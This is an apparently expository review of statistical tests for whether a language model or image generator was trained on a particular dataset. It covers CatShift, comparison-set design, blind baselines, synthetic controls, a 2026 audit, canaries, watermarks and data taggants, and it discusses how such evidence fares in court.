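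Model size mattered mainly for the hardest subsets. The appendix reports results for four Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The median p-value across the subsets hardly changed with size, but the largest p-value did. Duplicated text made detection easier, probably because models memorise repeated text more strongly. With 500 examples, p-values were more often below 0.1 for models trained on the original Pile than for models trained on a version without duplicates.

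In the false-positive check described earlier, Maini and colleagues compared two 500-text halves of each subset's held-out validation set. Finding no false positives in 20 subsets is weak evidence, because a test with a false positive rate of 10%, the maximum permitted, would still show none in 20 independent trials about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and a test with a rate of 14% would show none about 5% of the time.

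The absence of false positives also depended on how the researchers prepared the scores. They tried six ways of scaling the scores and handling extreme values, and three of these gave at least one false positive, always on books or patents. They then chose one of the other three.

The check also can't reveal whether the training texts differ from the validation texts for some reason other than training, because it compares two random halves of the validation set, which differ only by chance. Some of the single-score results suggest that the training and validation texts do differ in this way. On chat logs from Ubuntu support channels, a random training text had lower perplexity than a random unseen one only 30% of the time. Training on a text should not make a model worse at predicting it, and chance would rarely push this figure below 40%, even with only 100 texts of each kind. A stronger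 check would run the same training and validation texts through a model that had never trained on the Pile.

### When the service returns only text

Many commercial services return only the text of an answer. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called CatShift for this case, which requires the suspect model's provider to offer fine-tuning. The dataset's owner fine-tunes the model on some of their own documents and observes how much its answers change.

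The owner cuts each document in half and uses the first half as a prompt and the second as the desired continuation. The owner records the suspect model's continuations for a set of test documents, fine-tunes the model on 600 other documents from the same dataset, and records the continuations again. A program rates how similar in meaning each test document's two continuations are. The owner repeats the procedure with comparison documents and tests whether the similarity ratings of the two sets have different distributions.

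Xiong and colleagues expect the answers to change more if the model was originally trained on the dataset, because fine-tuning then reactivates patterns it already learned. The opposite also seems possible, since a model that already predicts a text well has little left to learn from it. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions in either direction, so a small p-value doesn't show which documents caused the larger change. Their explanation requires it to be the owner's documents.

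On the smallest Pythia model in the 2024 study, CatShift detected 15 of the Pile's 22 subsets at a cut-off of 0.1, with no false positives. Xiong and colleagues also report that it detects 21 of the 22 (95%) at a false positive rate of 5%, but they set that cut-off using subsets whose membership they already knew. An owner in a dispute doesn't have such subsets, so 15 of 22 is the better guide. CatShift missed fewer subsets on two small GPT-Neo models, but produced one false positive on each.

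The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through its fine-tuning service. The p-value was about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for books believed to be in its training data and 0.71 for books believed not to be. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, so this result depends on the benchmark's labels being right.

The test cost about $156 per dataset, but an owner would also have to upload hundreds of its documents to the company it suspects. That company could add noise to its model's outputs to hide the signal. In an experiment on one subset, this worked only when the noise more than doubled the model's perplexity. For the open models, the researchers also used the loss to choose which stage of the fine-tuned model to test, which an owner who sees only text could not do.

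*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for question-and-answer datasets by training comparison models, leaving the suspect model unchanged. The arbiter takes five open models not trained on the dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it. The arbiter then looks for "tainted" samples, which are questions where every fine-tuned copy gives an answer much closer to the dataset's than its original model does.

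In one public dataset, for example, the recorded answer to a question asking for the definition of a verb mentions a dog joining a bike ride. GPT-3.5 gave an ordinary definition before it was fine-tuned on the dataset and mentioned the dog afterwards.

The arbiter asks the suspect model the tainted questions. A question counts against the model if, for all five pairs, the model's answer is clearly closer to the fine-tuned copy's answer than to the original's. If more than half of the questions count against the model, the arbiter concludes that it was trained on the dataset. The test works without a comparison set but does not produce a p-value.

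For each of four public datasets, Zhou and colleagues tested 40 models, half of them trained on the dataset, and all 160 verdicts were correct. They then split each dataset in half, treated one half as the owner's, and fine-tuned independent models on the other. The test wrongly flagged five of 80 such models taken from the web. Using more reference models with more varied designs corrected three of the five errors, but it often left fewer than 50 tainted questions, so a few chance answers could change a verdict.

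A rival can also train on only part of the dataset. With 75% of the samples, the test missed two of 40 models. With 50%, it missed some models for every dataset, and as many as three in ten for two of the datasets. This follows from the majority rule, because half of the samples will include only about half of the tainted ones. Zhou and colleagues say that the method fails below 50% and argue that such cases call for membership inference on individual samples instead.

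These results also concern a relatively easy case. The models were fine-tuned on a small dataset for several passes, which probably left a much stronger trace than training once on a text among billions. GPT-3.5, the newest commercial model tested in either study, was several generations old by late 2026.

### Image generators

A diffusion model should predict the noise added to an image more accurately if it was trained on that image, so its prediction error is a simple sign of membership. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) found that this signal and three related ones were weak for single images. Across eight large models, with false alarms limited to 1%, the best result identified fewer than 6% of the training images, and the four methods averaged between 1% and about 2%.

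They therefore combined these signals with three new ones and tested sets of images. To compute one of the new signals, they find the fifth of the values in the model's internal version of an image that most affect the model's error, replace those values with noise, and measure how well the model restores them. This requires gradients, so the arbitrator must have access to the model's weights. Some of the other signals require access only to the model's noise predictions.

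The test closely follows the one for language models. An artist or photo agency supplies published images as the suspect set and unpublished ones for comparison. The arbitrator uses part of each set to train a scoring model, then runs a t-test on the rest. In the most favourable cases, 70 images were enough to detect training with more than 99% confidence.

Other image generators, called autoregressive models, divide a picture into tokens and predict them step by step, much as language models do with text, so a test can use their token probabilities directly. Developers train these models both with and without a label such as "dog", so Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, also measured how much the label changes the probability of an image's tokens. The change tended to be larger for training images.

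On the largest model, VAR-d30, this identified 94.6% of training images individually, with false positives limited to 1%. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the average scores of training and unseen images differ by nearly four standard deviations. A test that pools scores across images therefore needs very few of them. The table shows how many the researchers needed to reach the 1% significance level, first with the 2024 language-model procedure and then after two changes.

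| Model | 2024 procedure | Scores added without learned weights | New scores as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAR-d30 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| RAR-XXL | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| VAR-d16 | 2,000 | 600 | 100 |
| MAR-H | 900 | 800 | 300 |
| MAR-B | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The first change was to put all the scores on the same scale and add them up. This worked because every score was higher on average for training images. It also left free the examples that the regression would have used. The two MAR models were the hardest to test, and Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute this to the small diffusion model inside them. For the ordinary diffusion models in their comparison, the researchers needed at least 200 images. That is more than CDI's best case of 70, probably because the two figures come from different models.

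Łapacz and colleagues moved from asking whether a generator used a dataset to estimating how much of it the generator used. They treat the scores in the suspect set as a mixture:

p_U(s) = π · p_M(s) + (1 − π) · p_N(s)

Here p_U is the distribution of scores in the suspect set, p_M and p_N are the distributions for training images and unseen images, and π is the share of the suspect set that the model trained on. The owner doesn't know p_M, so the method finds the largest part of the suspect set that unseen images could account for and attributes the rest to training. It uses artificial variations of the owner's pictures as the unseen images.

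On RAR-XXL, the estimated share was wrong by about six percentage points on average. With 1,000 images, the estimate took about 43 minutes on one processor, whereas an earlier method requires training at least one imitation of the model, which would take more than 1,500 hours. But the experiments did not test the case where the true share, π, is zero, so they do not show what the estimate would be for a rival's model trained without the dataset. Even a small error there could look like evidence of copying.

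### What the learned scores lose

The margin had two advantages over these scores. An owner could estimate it from a model's labels alone, whereas most of the newer tests need probabilities, noise predictions or weights. Researchers also had a reason to expect training to change the margin in one direction, and the toy classifier showed how this could happen.

The 2021 regressor learned from the owner's model, but the 2024 regression learns its weights from the suspect model. Its labels mark only which set each text came from. If the sets differ in any way that affects the 52 scores, the regression can learn that difference, which will then appear in the t-test as evidence of training.

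Training on a text should make it easier for the model to predict, but the test doesn't require the difference to be in that direction. On seven of the Pile's 20 subsets, the regression gave perplexity a weight that made text look more like training data when it was harder to predict. Many of the scores overlap, so one weight on its own may mean little. Still, the company could win its case just because its published reports are harder to predict than its drafts.

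Kowalczuk and colleagues added the scores without learned weights, which fixes in advance the direction of difference that counts as evidence of training. This would protect an honest rival if the published reports were harder to predict than the drafts, but not if an editor had made them easier to predict.

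## The comparison set

The machine-parts company needs comparison texts that went through the same editing as its published reports, so that an editor's changes don't look like evidence of training. These texts should differ from the reports only in that the rival could not have trained on them.

### The premise

Suppose an arbiter scores n texts from each set with a model that never trained on the suspect set. The two sets are exchangeable if the 2n scores would be equally probable in any other order. A test could then distinguish the real "suspect" and "comparison" labels from shuffled ones only by chance.

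The suspect model must also never have been trained on the comparison set, or the test may fail to detect that it was trained on the owner's dataset. This condition is hard to maintain because a developer can train its next model on any comparison data that the owner discloses, as Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*.

*Excess Separability* turns exchangeability into a practical check. If the model did not train on the data, someone who sees only the text of an item should do no better than chance at saying which set it came from. The paper accepts three ways of building such sets. The first, random assignment, is the only exact one. For example, the company could toss a coin for each finished report to decide whether to publish it or keep it private. The second is to commission a matching set, as the makers of GSM1k did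 for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They matched the new problems to the old ones on how many people solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. The third is to use a held-out part of the same collection, which works only for some collections.

Few owners tossed coins before publishing, so most have to make do with whatever unpublished or later material they have.

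**Unpublished drafts.** The rejected drafts that Maini and colleagues suggested may be a poor match for the printed version, because the author presumably chose that version for being better. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a final version will usually differ from earlier drafts in quality, completeness and structure, so a model might prefer it without having trained on it. Drafts can also weaken the owner's case, because they share many sentences with the printed text and a model trained on that text will also predict the drafts well.

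A newspaper can be sure that a model did not train on articles written after the model's release. But those articles mention new people and events, so even a model that never trained on the newspaper's older articles will predict the later ones less well.

**Another author in the same genre.** Two crime novelists differ in vocabulary, sentence length and the names of their characters. One may also be more famous, in which case a model will have been trained on reviews of that author's books and quotations from them, even if it was never trained on the books. *Excess Separability* rules out comparisons between different sources or different periods.

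### Text that gives away its date

WikiMIA, a widely used collection for testing membership attacks, takes its training examples from Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and its unseen examples from articles about events after the start of 2023. On this collection, the Min-K% score (based on a text's least likely words) ranked a random training text as more familiar than a random unseen one nearly 70% of the time. When Maini and colleagues tried the score on Wikipedia passages from the Pile, where the training and validation passages came from the same period, it did no better than chance.

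They then replaced WikiMIA's older articles with Wikipedia passages from the Pile's validation set. The Pythia models had not trained on either these passages or the post-2023 articles, so there was no membership to detect. When one passage from each set was compared, the score still ranked the older one as more familiar 70% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a t-test on just 100 texts from each set would typically give a p-value below one in a million for a difference of this size.

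In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how much of these attacks' success is possible without querying the suspect model. A blind classifier sees only the texts, so it cannot detect whether the model was trained on them. If it can still tell the two sets apart, they are not exchangeable.

Das and colleagues' simplest classifier extracted every date in a text and labeled the text a training example if all the dates were before 2023. With false positives limited to 5%, it identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's training texts. A classifier that used the words in each text identified 94.7%, while the best published attack with access to a model had identified 43.2%. Blind classifiers, which have no access to a model, beat the best reported attacks on all eight collections in the study.

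Researchers had tried to remove the problem from some of these collections. One compared physics, mathematics and computing papers from February 2023 with those from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting term linked to a conference deadline. Checking for a few words typical of the February papers identified 2.7% of them, with false positives limited to 1%, while the best attack that used a model identified 2.5%.

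Words that appear in only 2.7% of February papers are nearly useless for judging one paper, but dataset inference pools many. Among 1,000 papers from each month, those words would appear in about 27 of the February papers and 10 of the March papers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 0.2% of the time. If the words also affected the suspect model's scores, the difference between the months could be mistaken for evidence of training.

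Matching two sets on average does not solve this either. For another collection, researchers chose image captions so that a classifier could not easily tell the two sets apart on average. Das and colleagues instead looked for unusual captions, starting with those containing rare characters such as stray Russian letters. They identified 8.9% of the training examples, compared with 2.5% for the best previous attack.

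An arbiter can therefore reject a comparison set if a blind classifier succeeds. If the classifier fails, that is weaker evidence that the set is sound, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

### One blogger, divided at random

Zhao and colleagues tried what should have been an ideal case. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger on related topics, shuffled them and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model once on the first group. They then ran the 2024 test on the other two groups, which the model had not trained on, using the second as the suspect set and the third as the comparison set.

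The test still flagged the model as trained on the dataset. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post, and below 0.001 with 10, 15, 20 or 25. A blind classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, with a success rate of 52.0% at five passages per post and 58.6% at 25 (chance is 50%).

In the split-CIFAR experiment, the comparison images came from a separate test set that may have differed from the other images. That can't explain the failure here, because a random shuffle produced both groups. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in content, since each post has its own topic and vocabulary, and they note that taking more passages from each post widens the gap.

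The cause may be the same as with the twenty photographs of one bearing. The shuffle made the posts exchangeable, but the test treats every passage as an independent observation. Suppose each post has 25 passages, and the scores of passages from the same post have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of a group's average is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times what the t-test assumes, and a test at the 5% level flags a model that wasn't trained on the dataset about 19% of the time. The error would be larger if passages from the same post appeared both in the data used to fit the regression and in the final test, because the regression could then learn which topics belong to which group.

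If this explanation is right, random division still works if the arbiter keeps each post whole when splitting the data and counts it once. The five results share one blogger and one model, so they are not five separate failures. But they show that an owner can follow the advice to divide similar data at random and still accuse an honest developer.

### Comparison texts written by a machine

Zhao and colleagues proposed generating the comparison set, which would help owners who have already published everything. In outline:

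1. The arbiter cuts the owner's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and divides them into two piles.
2. The arbiter fine-tunes a language model, the generator, on the first pile so that it learns to write like the owner.
3. The arbiter cuts each passage in the second pile into a beginning and an ending. The generator reads the beginning and writes a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set, and the generated ones become the comparison set.
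4. A small text-only classifier learns to tell real endings from generated ones. A second, combined classifier learns the same task but also sees the suspect model's membership scores.
5. On fresh pairs of endings, a t-test checks whether the combined classifier separates real from generated better than the text-only one does.

Suppose that for one pair, the text-only classifier gives the generated ending a 55% chance of being generated and the real ending 47%, a gap of 8 points. The combined classifier gives 60% and 42%, a gap of 18 points. Adding the suspect model's scores has widened the gap by 10 points. The test averages this change in the gap over 1,000 pairs.

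The third step matters because most generated text is easy to recognise. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the posts, a classifier ranked the real and generated texts correctly 99.0% of the time, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". With generated endings, the figure fell to 52.2%. The method also requires every membership score to count in the expected direction, because generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

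On the blog, the new test gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not. On 16 subsets of the Pile, with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters, the p-values were at most 0.04 for training text and at least 0.06 for other text. At the 5% level used in the paper, the test was correct in every case.

According to the paper's text, all the p-values for untrained text were above 0.1, but its table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. These four would be false positives at the 10% level, which Maini and colleagues used in 2024. The table below shows these four p-values next to the blog results and the weakest correct detection. The percentages are how often each classifier ranked a generated ending above a real one.

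| Text | Model trained on it | Text-only classifier | Combined classifier | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blog | Yes | 53.8% | 55.6% | 0.01 |
| Blog | No | 53.8% | 53.9% | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia | Yes | 56.0% | 56.8% | 0.04 |
| StackExchange | No | 53.0% | 55.0% | 0.06 |
| GitHub | No | 53.9% | 55.4% | 0.07 |
| EuroParl | No | 51.4% | 53.9% | 0.07 |
| FreeLaw | No | 51.4% | 53.9% | 0.09 |

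On EuroParl and FreeLaw, the suspect model's scores added 2.5 points for text it had never trained on, more than the 1.8 points they added for the blog posts it had trained on. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' argument that any advantage of the combined classifier must come from membership. A likely reason is that the text-only classifier is a tiny network that learned from 2,000 endings, whereas the suspect model learned from a vast amount of text, so its scores can help recognise machine writing whether or not it trained on the originals. The arbiter could reduce this problem by also giving the text-only classifier the scores of another large model that had not trained on the owner's data.

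### The 2026 audit

The Pile's subsets are large, and a real owner may have far less text. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) examined whether such tests work on benchmarks, the question sets developers use to compare models. They ran the 2024 test, the generated-text version and a third method, CoDeC, on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. CoDeC measures how often a model becomes less confident about an example when it is first given another example from the same dataset. Frequent drops in confidence suggest that the model was trained on that dataset.

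Only 201 of the 335 outcomes (60%) were correct. This is a poor result, because a test that never flagged anything would be right about all the data a model had not trained on.

The audit began with 2,000 documents from each of four Pile subsets, tested on four sizes of Pythia model. This gave 16 cases where the model had trained on the text and 16 where it had not. The third row of the table comes from a rerun that used comparison texts released by Zhao and colleagues. The generator that produced those texts had been trained on nearly all of each subset.

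| Method | Trained cases flagged, of 16 | Untrained cases flagged, of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 test, real comparison set | 12 | 0 |
| Generated comparison set, small generator data | 0 | 4 |
| Generated comparison set, large generator data | 7 | 0 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 16 |

When the generator was trained on only 2,000 documents, a text-only classifier could tell its endings from real ones 79% to 90% of the time, and the membership scores could add little to that accuracy. When the generator was trained on the larger set, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 51% and 57% and the false accusations disappeared, but the test still missed nine of the 16 cases where the model had been trained on the dataset. The audit used longer endings and fewer membership scores than Zhao and colleagues did, which may account for some of the misses.

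The 2024 test did well here because the Pile comes with a suitable held-out set. It did worse on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers disclose its training data. OLMo 2 was trained on the training questions of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or DROP. The test flagged all three benchmarks at each of three model sizes, so six of its nine positive results were false. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty, style or construction, even though they seem comparable.

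In a family of Polish language models, the test flagged the data for alignment, a late stage of training, in all five base models, even though they had not yet gone through that stage. It missed the instruction data in nearly every case where a later model had trained on it. The comparison sets for that data held only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested commercial models whose training data is secret. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that the 2024 test did not flag on GSM8K, and they infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on those questions. The result is weak evidence for this, because the test often missed known training data elsewhere in the audit.

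### Correcting for the difference

Two other methods from 2026 assume that the sets will differ and try to correct for it. Łapacz and colleagues estimate how much of a picture collection a generator used by comparing the collection with artificial variations of its pictures. These variations carry faint traces of the program that made them, so the researchers pass the owner's pictures through the same program's compression and decompression steps to give both sets similar traces.

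The program also has to belong to a different family from the suspect model. A diffusion model processes pictures made by another diffusion model unusually easily, so they would look like training data. Owners without a good generator from a different family cannot use the method.

The method worked much less well on the one diffusion model tested than on the four autoregressive ones. With 1,000 pictures, the estimated share was wrong by 22 to 28 percentage points on average, depending on the estimator. Using real unseen pictures reduced the error to 7 to 10 points. On the diffusion model, compressing the owner's pictures increased the error instead of lowering it.

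Łapacz and colleagues rely on dataset inference to establish whether a model used any of the pictures, but the tests they cite need real held-out data. An owner without such data has to assume that a rival used some of the collection before estimating how much.

*Excess Separability* uses a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish the suspect set from the comparison set based on the model's internal values. To estimate how much of the classifier's success comes from ordinary differences in the text, the method also divides unseen texts into two groups that differ about as much as the two sets do. It subtracts the results for these groups from the results for the two sets and tests what remains. The method requires the model's weights and twice as many comparison texts as suspect texts, and the comparison texts must still be exchangeable with the suspect ones.

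The correction was too noisy. Across repeated runs with different random divisions, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the test result varied by chance. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value of the paper's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and the method then gave no verdict. The method also failed to detect training in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions.

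### Whether anyone can know the false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that better comparison sets cannot rescue these tests. To make a convincing accusation, an owner has to show that a model trained without the data would rarely give the same result. If T is the test's score for model f on data x, and S is the range of scores that leads to an accusation, the false positive rate is

Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], for models f trained without x

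The probability is over different models, with the data held fixed. To measure it, the owner would have to train many models like the suspect one, but without the data. An outsider doesn't know the developer's other training data or training methods, and training even one such model would cost too much.

Owners instead run the test on other texts, which holds the model fixed and varies the data. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example to show that the two rates can differ. Suppose half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on it by luck, the other half have a loss of 1, and every model has a loss of 1 on all other unseen texts. An owner who treats a loss below 0.5 as evidence of training will wrongly accuse half of all honest developers, but will find no errors when checking the rule on the other texts.

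They do accept one way around this, which is for the owner to choose x at random. Suppose the owner draws x from a set X of equally likely alternatives, and an honest model does not depend on the draw. The owner ranks all the alternatives by the model's loss and makes an accusation if x is among the k lowest. Then

false positive rate ≤ k/|X|

where |X| is the number of alternatives. The proof is short. In any given model, however strange, at most k alternatives can be among the k lowest, so a random draw hits one of them with probability at most k/|X|. The randomness now comes from the owner's draw, so nobody has to train another model.

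This result also suggests the best reply to Zhang and colleagues, which is that an owner can randomise whole documents. Suppose the company sorts 40 similar reports into 20 pairs and tosses a coin to decide which report in each pair to publish. A model that does not depend on the tosses will score the published report higher in at least 15 of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. The model's quirks cannot raise this rate of false accusations, because they are unrelated to the tosses. The false positive rate is therefore unknowable only if the owner did not randomise. Zhang and colleagues also say that a careful choice of data can make the held-out approach sound.

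Their remaining objection is that publishing a randomly chosen text can change the rest of the web, so a model can depend on the random choice without being trained on the text itself. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that the book could equally well have been about "Leo Osborne", and that a developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The resulting model will still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because it was trained on encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan writing that use the name.

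This matters more the further a document spreads. It would ruin a test on a famous novel but might hardly affect one on bearing reports that few people quote. If customers copied passages into a public forum, a positive result would correctly show that the company's writing had reached the rival's model, but not that the rival had trained on the reports themselves. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) similarly argues that a test with access only to the model can't distinguish exposure to one record from exposure to a family of near-copies.

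In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training directly. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on subject and difficulty, chose one from each pair by coin toss, and added the chosen documents to the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training. They could then compare this model with a version its developers had already released, which was trained on the same data without the added documents.

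Log-probability also rose for papers the model had not trained on, because it had trained on similar ones. The average rise was 0.0421 per token, which makes each token about 4% more likely. A paper the model had trained on gained only 0.0232 more than its unused partner. An owner who only compared the suspect model's scores with the older version's would have mistaken the general rise for a sign of training on a particular paper. Comparing each paper with its partner removes the general rise, because it affects both.

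With this design, 13 pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. Single documents remained hard to judge. With false positives limited to 1%, the researchers' main score identified 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on.

The 13-pair figure depends on comparing the model with the near-identical version, which no real owner would have. The test needed 14 pairs with a version trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the version published before the final stage of training. Owners testing a commercial model would usually have none of these, and scores that used no second model were close to chance for single documents. The experiment also did not test Zhang and colleagues' main objection, because nobody quoted or discussed the chosen documents between the coin toss and the training.

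### Marks chosen at random

Zhang and colleagues prefer evidence based on random text that no reader would repeat, which avoids the effects of publication. The company could add a meaningless random code, called a canary, to the hidden part of each web page and record the codes it might have used instead. If it accuses its rival only when the rival's model assigns the true code a higher probability than 99% of the alternatives, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. The method works only if the canary remains after the developer cleans the data, and cleaning may remove a code hidden in a page's formatting.

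They also accept watermarks, which spread a random pattern through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the writing program chooses words from one list slightly more often. A model that trains on the text picks up some of this bias, and researchers have detected it even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

*Data Taggants*, by Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi (2025), applies random marks to collections of labelled pictures. The owner creates ten secret keys, each pairing a picture of random noise with a label drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The owner then faintly alters 0.1% of the real pictures, without changing their labels. The alterations are calculated so that a model trained on these pictures also learns to give the secret labels to the noise pictures, which are not in its training data.

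To test a rival's model, the owner shows it the ten noise pictures and counts how often the secret label is among its top ten answers. An honest model has no reason to prefer a label that the owner drew at random, so it succeeds with probability 10/1,000, or 1%, on each key. The chance of at least two successes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

The calculation needs no comparison set and no assumption about how models that weren't trained on the dataset treat similar pictures. Bouaziz and colleagues criticise the 2021 version of dataset inference for relying on such an assumption without testing it.

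The calculation is not quite exact, because they generated 20 keys and kept the ten that were easiest to teach, which could favour labels that many models already associate with noise. But the ten chosen keys cannot have more successes than all 20 did, so the false positive rate for two successes is at most 1.7%.

In the main experiment, four models trained on the marked pictures included the secret label in their top answers for an average of 87.5% of the keys. The test detected all four, and they were no less accurate on ordinary pictures than models trained on unmarked ones. When the rival prepared its pictures differently from the owner, the share of keys that worked fell to 32.5% in one case and to 15% in another, where some copies would escape detection. Results were also less conclusive when the rival used a very different network design.

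Unlike dataset inference, marking has to be prepared in advance. The machine-parts company cannot mark photographs that the rival already has, but it can mark the next batch or hold back a random part of it.

### Evidence in court

In the lawsuits that Zhang and colleagues discuss, plaintiffs typically rely on extraction, the third kind of evidence the paper accepts. They show that the model can reproduce part of their work, as The New York Times did in its case against OpenAI. If a short prompt makes a model continue a long and unusual passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But nobody can count the plausible continuations, so extraction doesn't give an exact false positive rate either.

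Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed instead to ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books. That is weaker evidence, because a model could have learned the plots from encyclopedia pages.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) suggest that a defendant could challenge a membership test before a judge or jury by running the same test on examples that closely resemble the disputed ones but were not in the training data. In their experiments, the tests often flagged these similar examples as training data too. This would weaken a claim about a single record. A dataset owner using dataset inference could prepare for this challenge by showing in advance that the test does not flag a second unpublished set.

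The estimate of how much data a model was trained on might also matter in court. Łapacz and colleagues note that American judges weighing fair use consider how much of a copyrighted work the defendant used. However, the researchers' method measures how much of a collection was used, and each picture in the collection may be a separate work.

Maini and colleagues warn that developers may refuse an arbiter's queries unless the law requires them to answer. A court that can compel answers might instead order the developer to disclose its training data. Zarzecki and colleagues consider disclosure the most reliable basis for claims about what a model was trained on, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.
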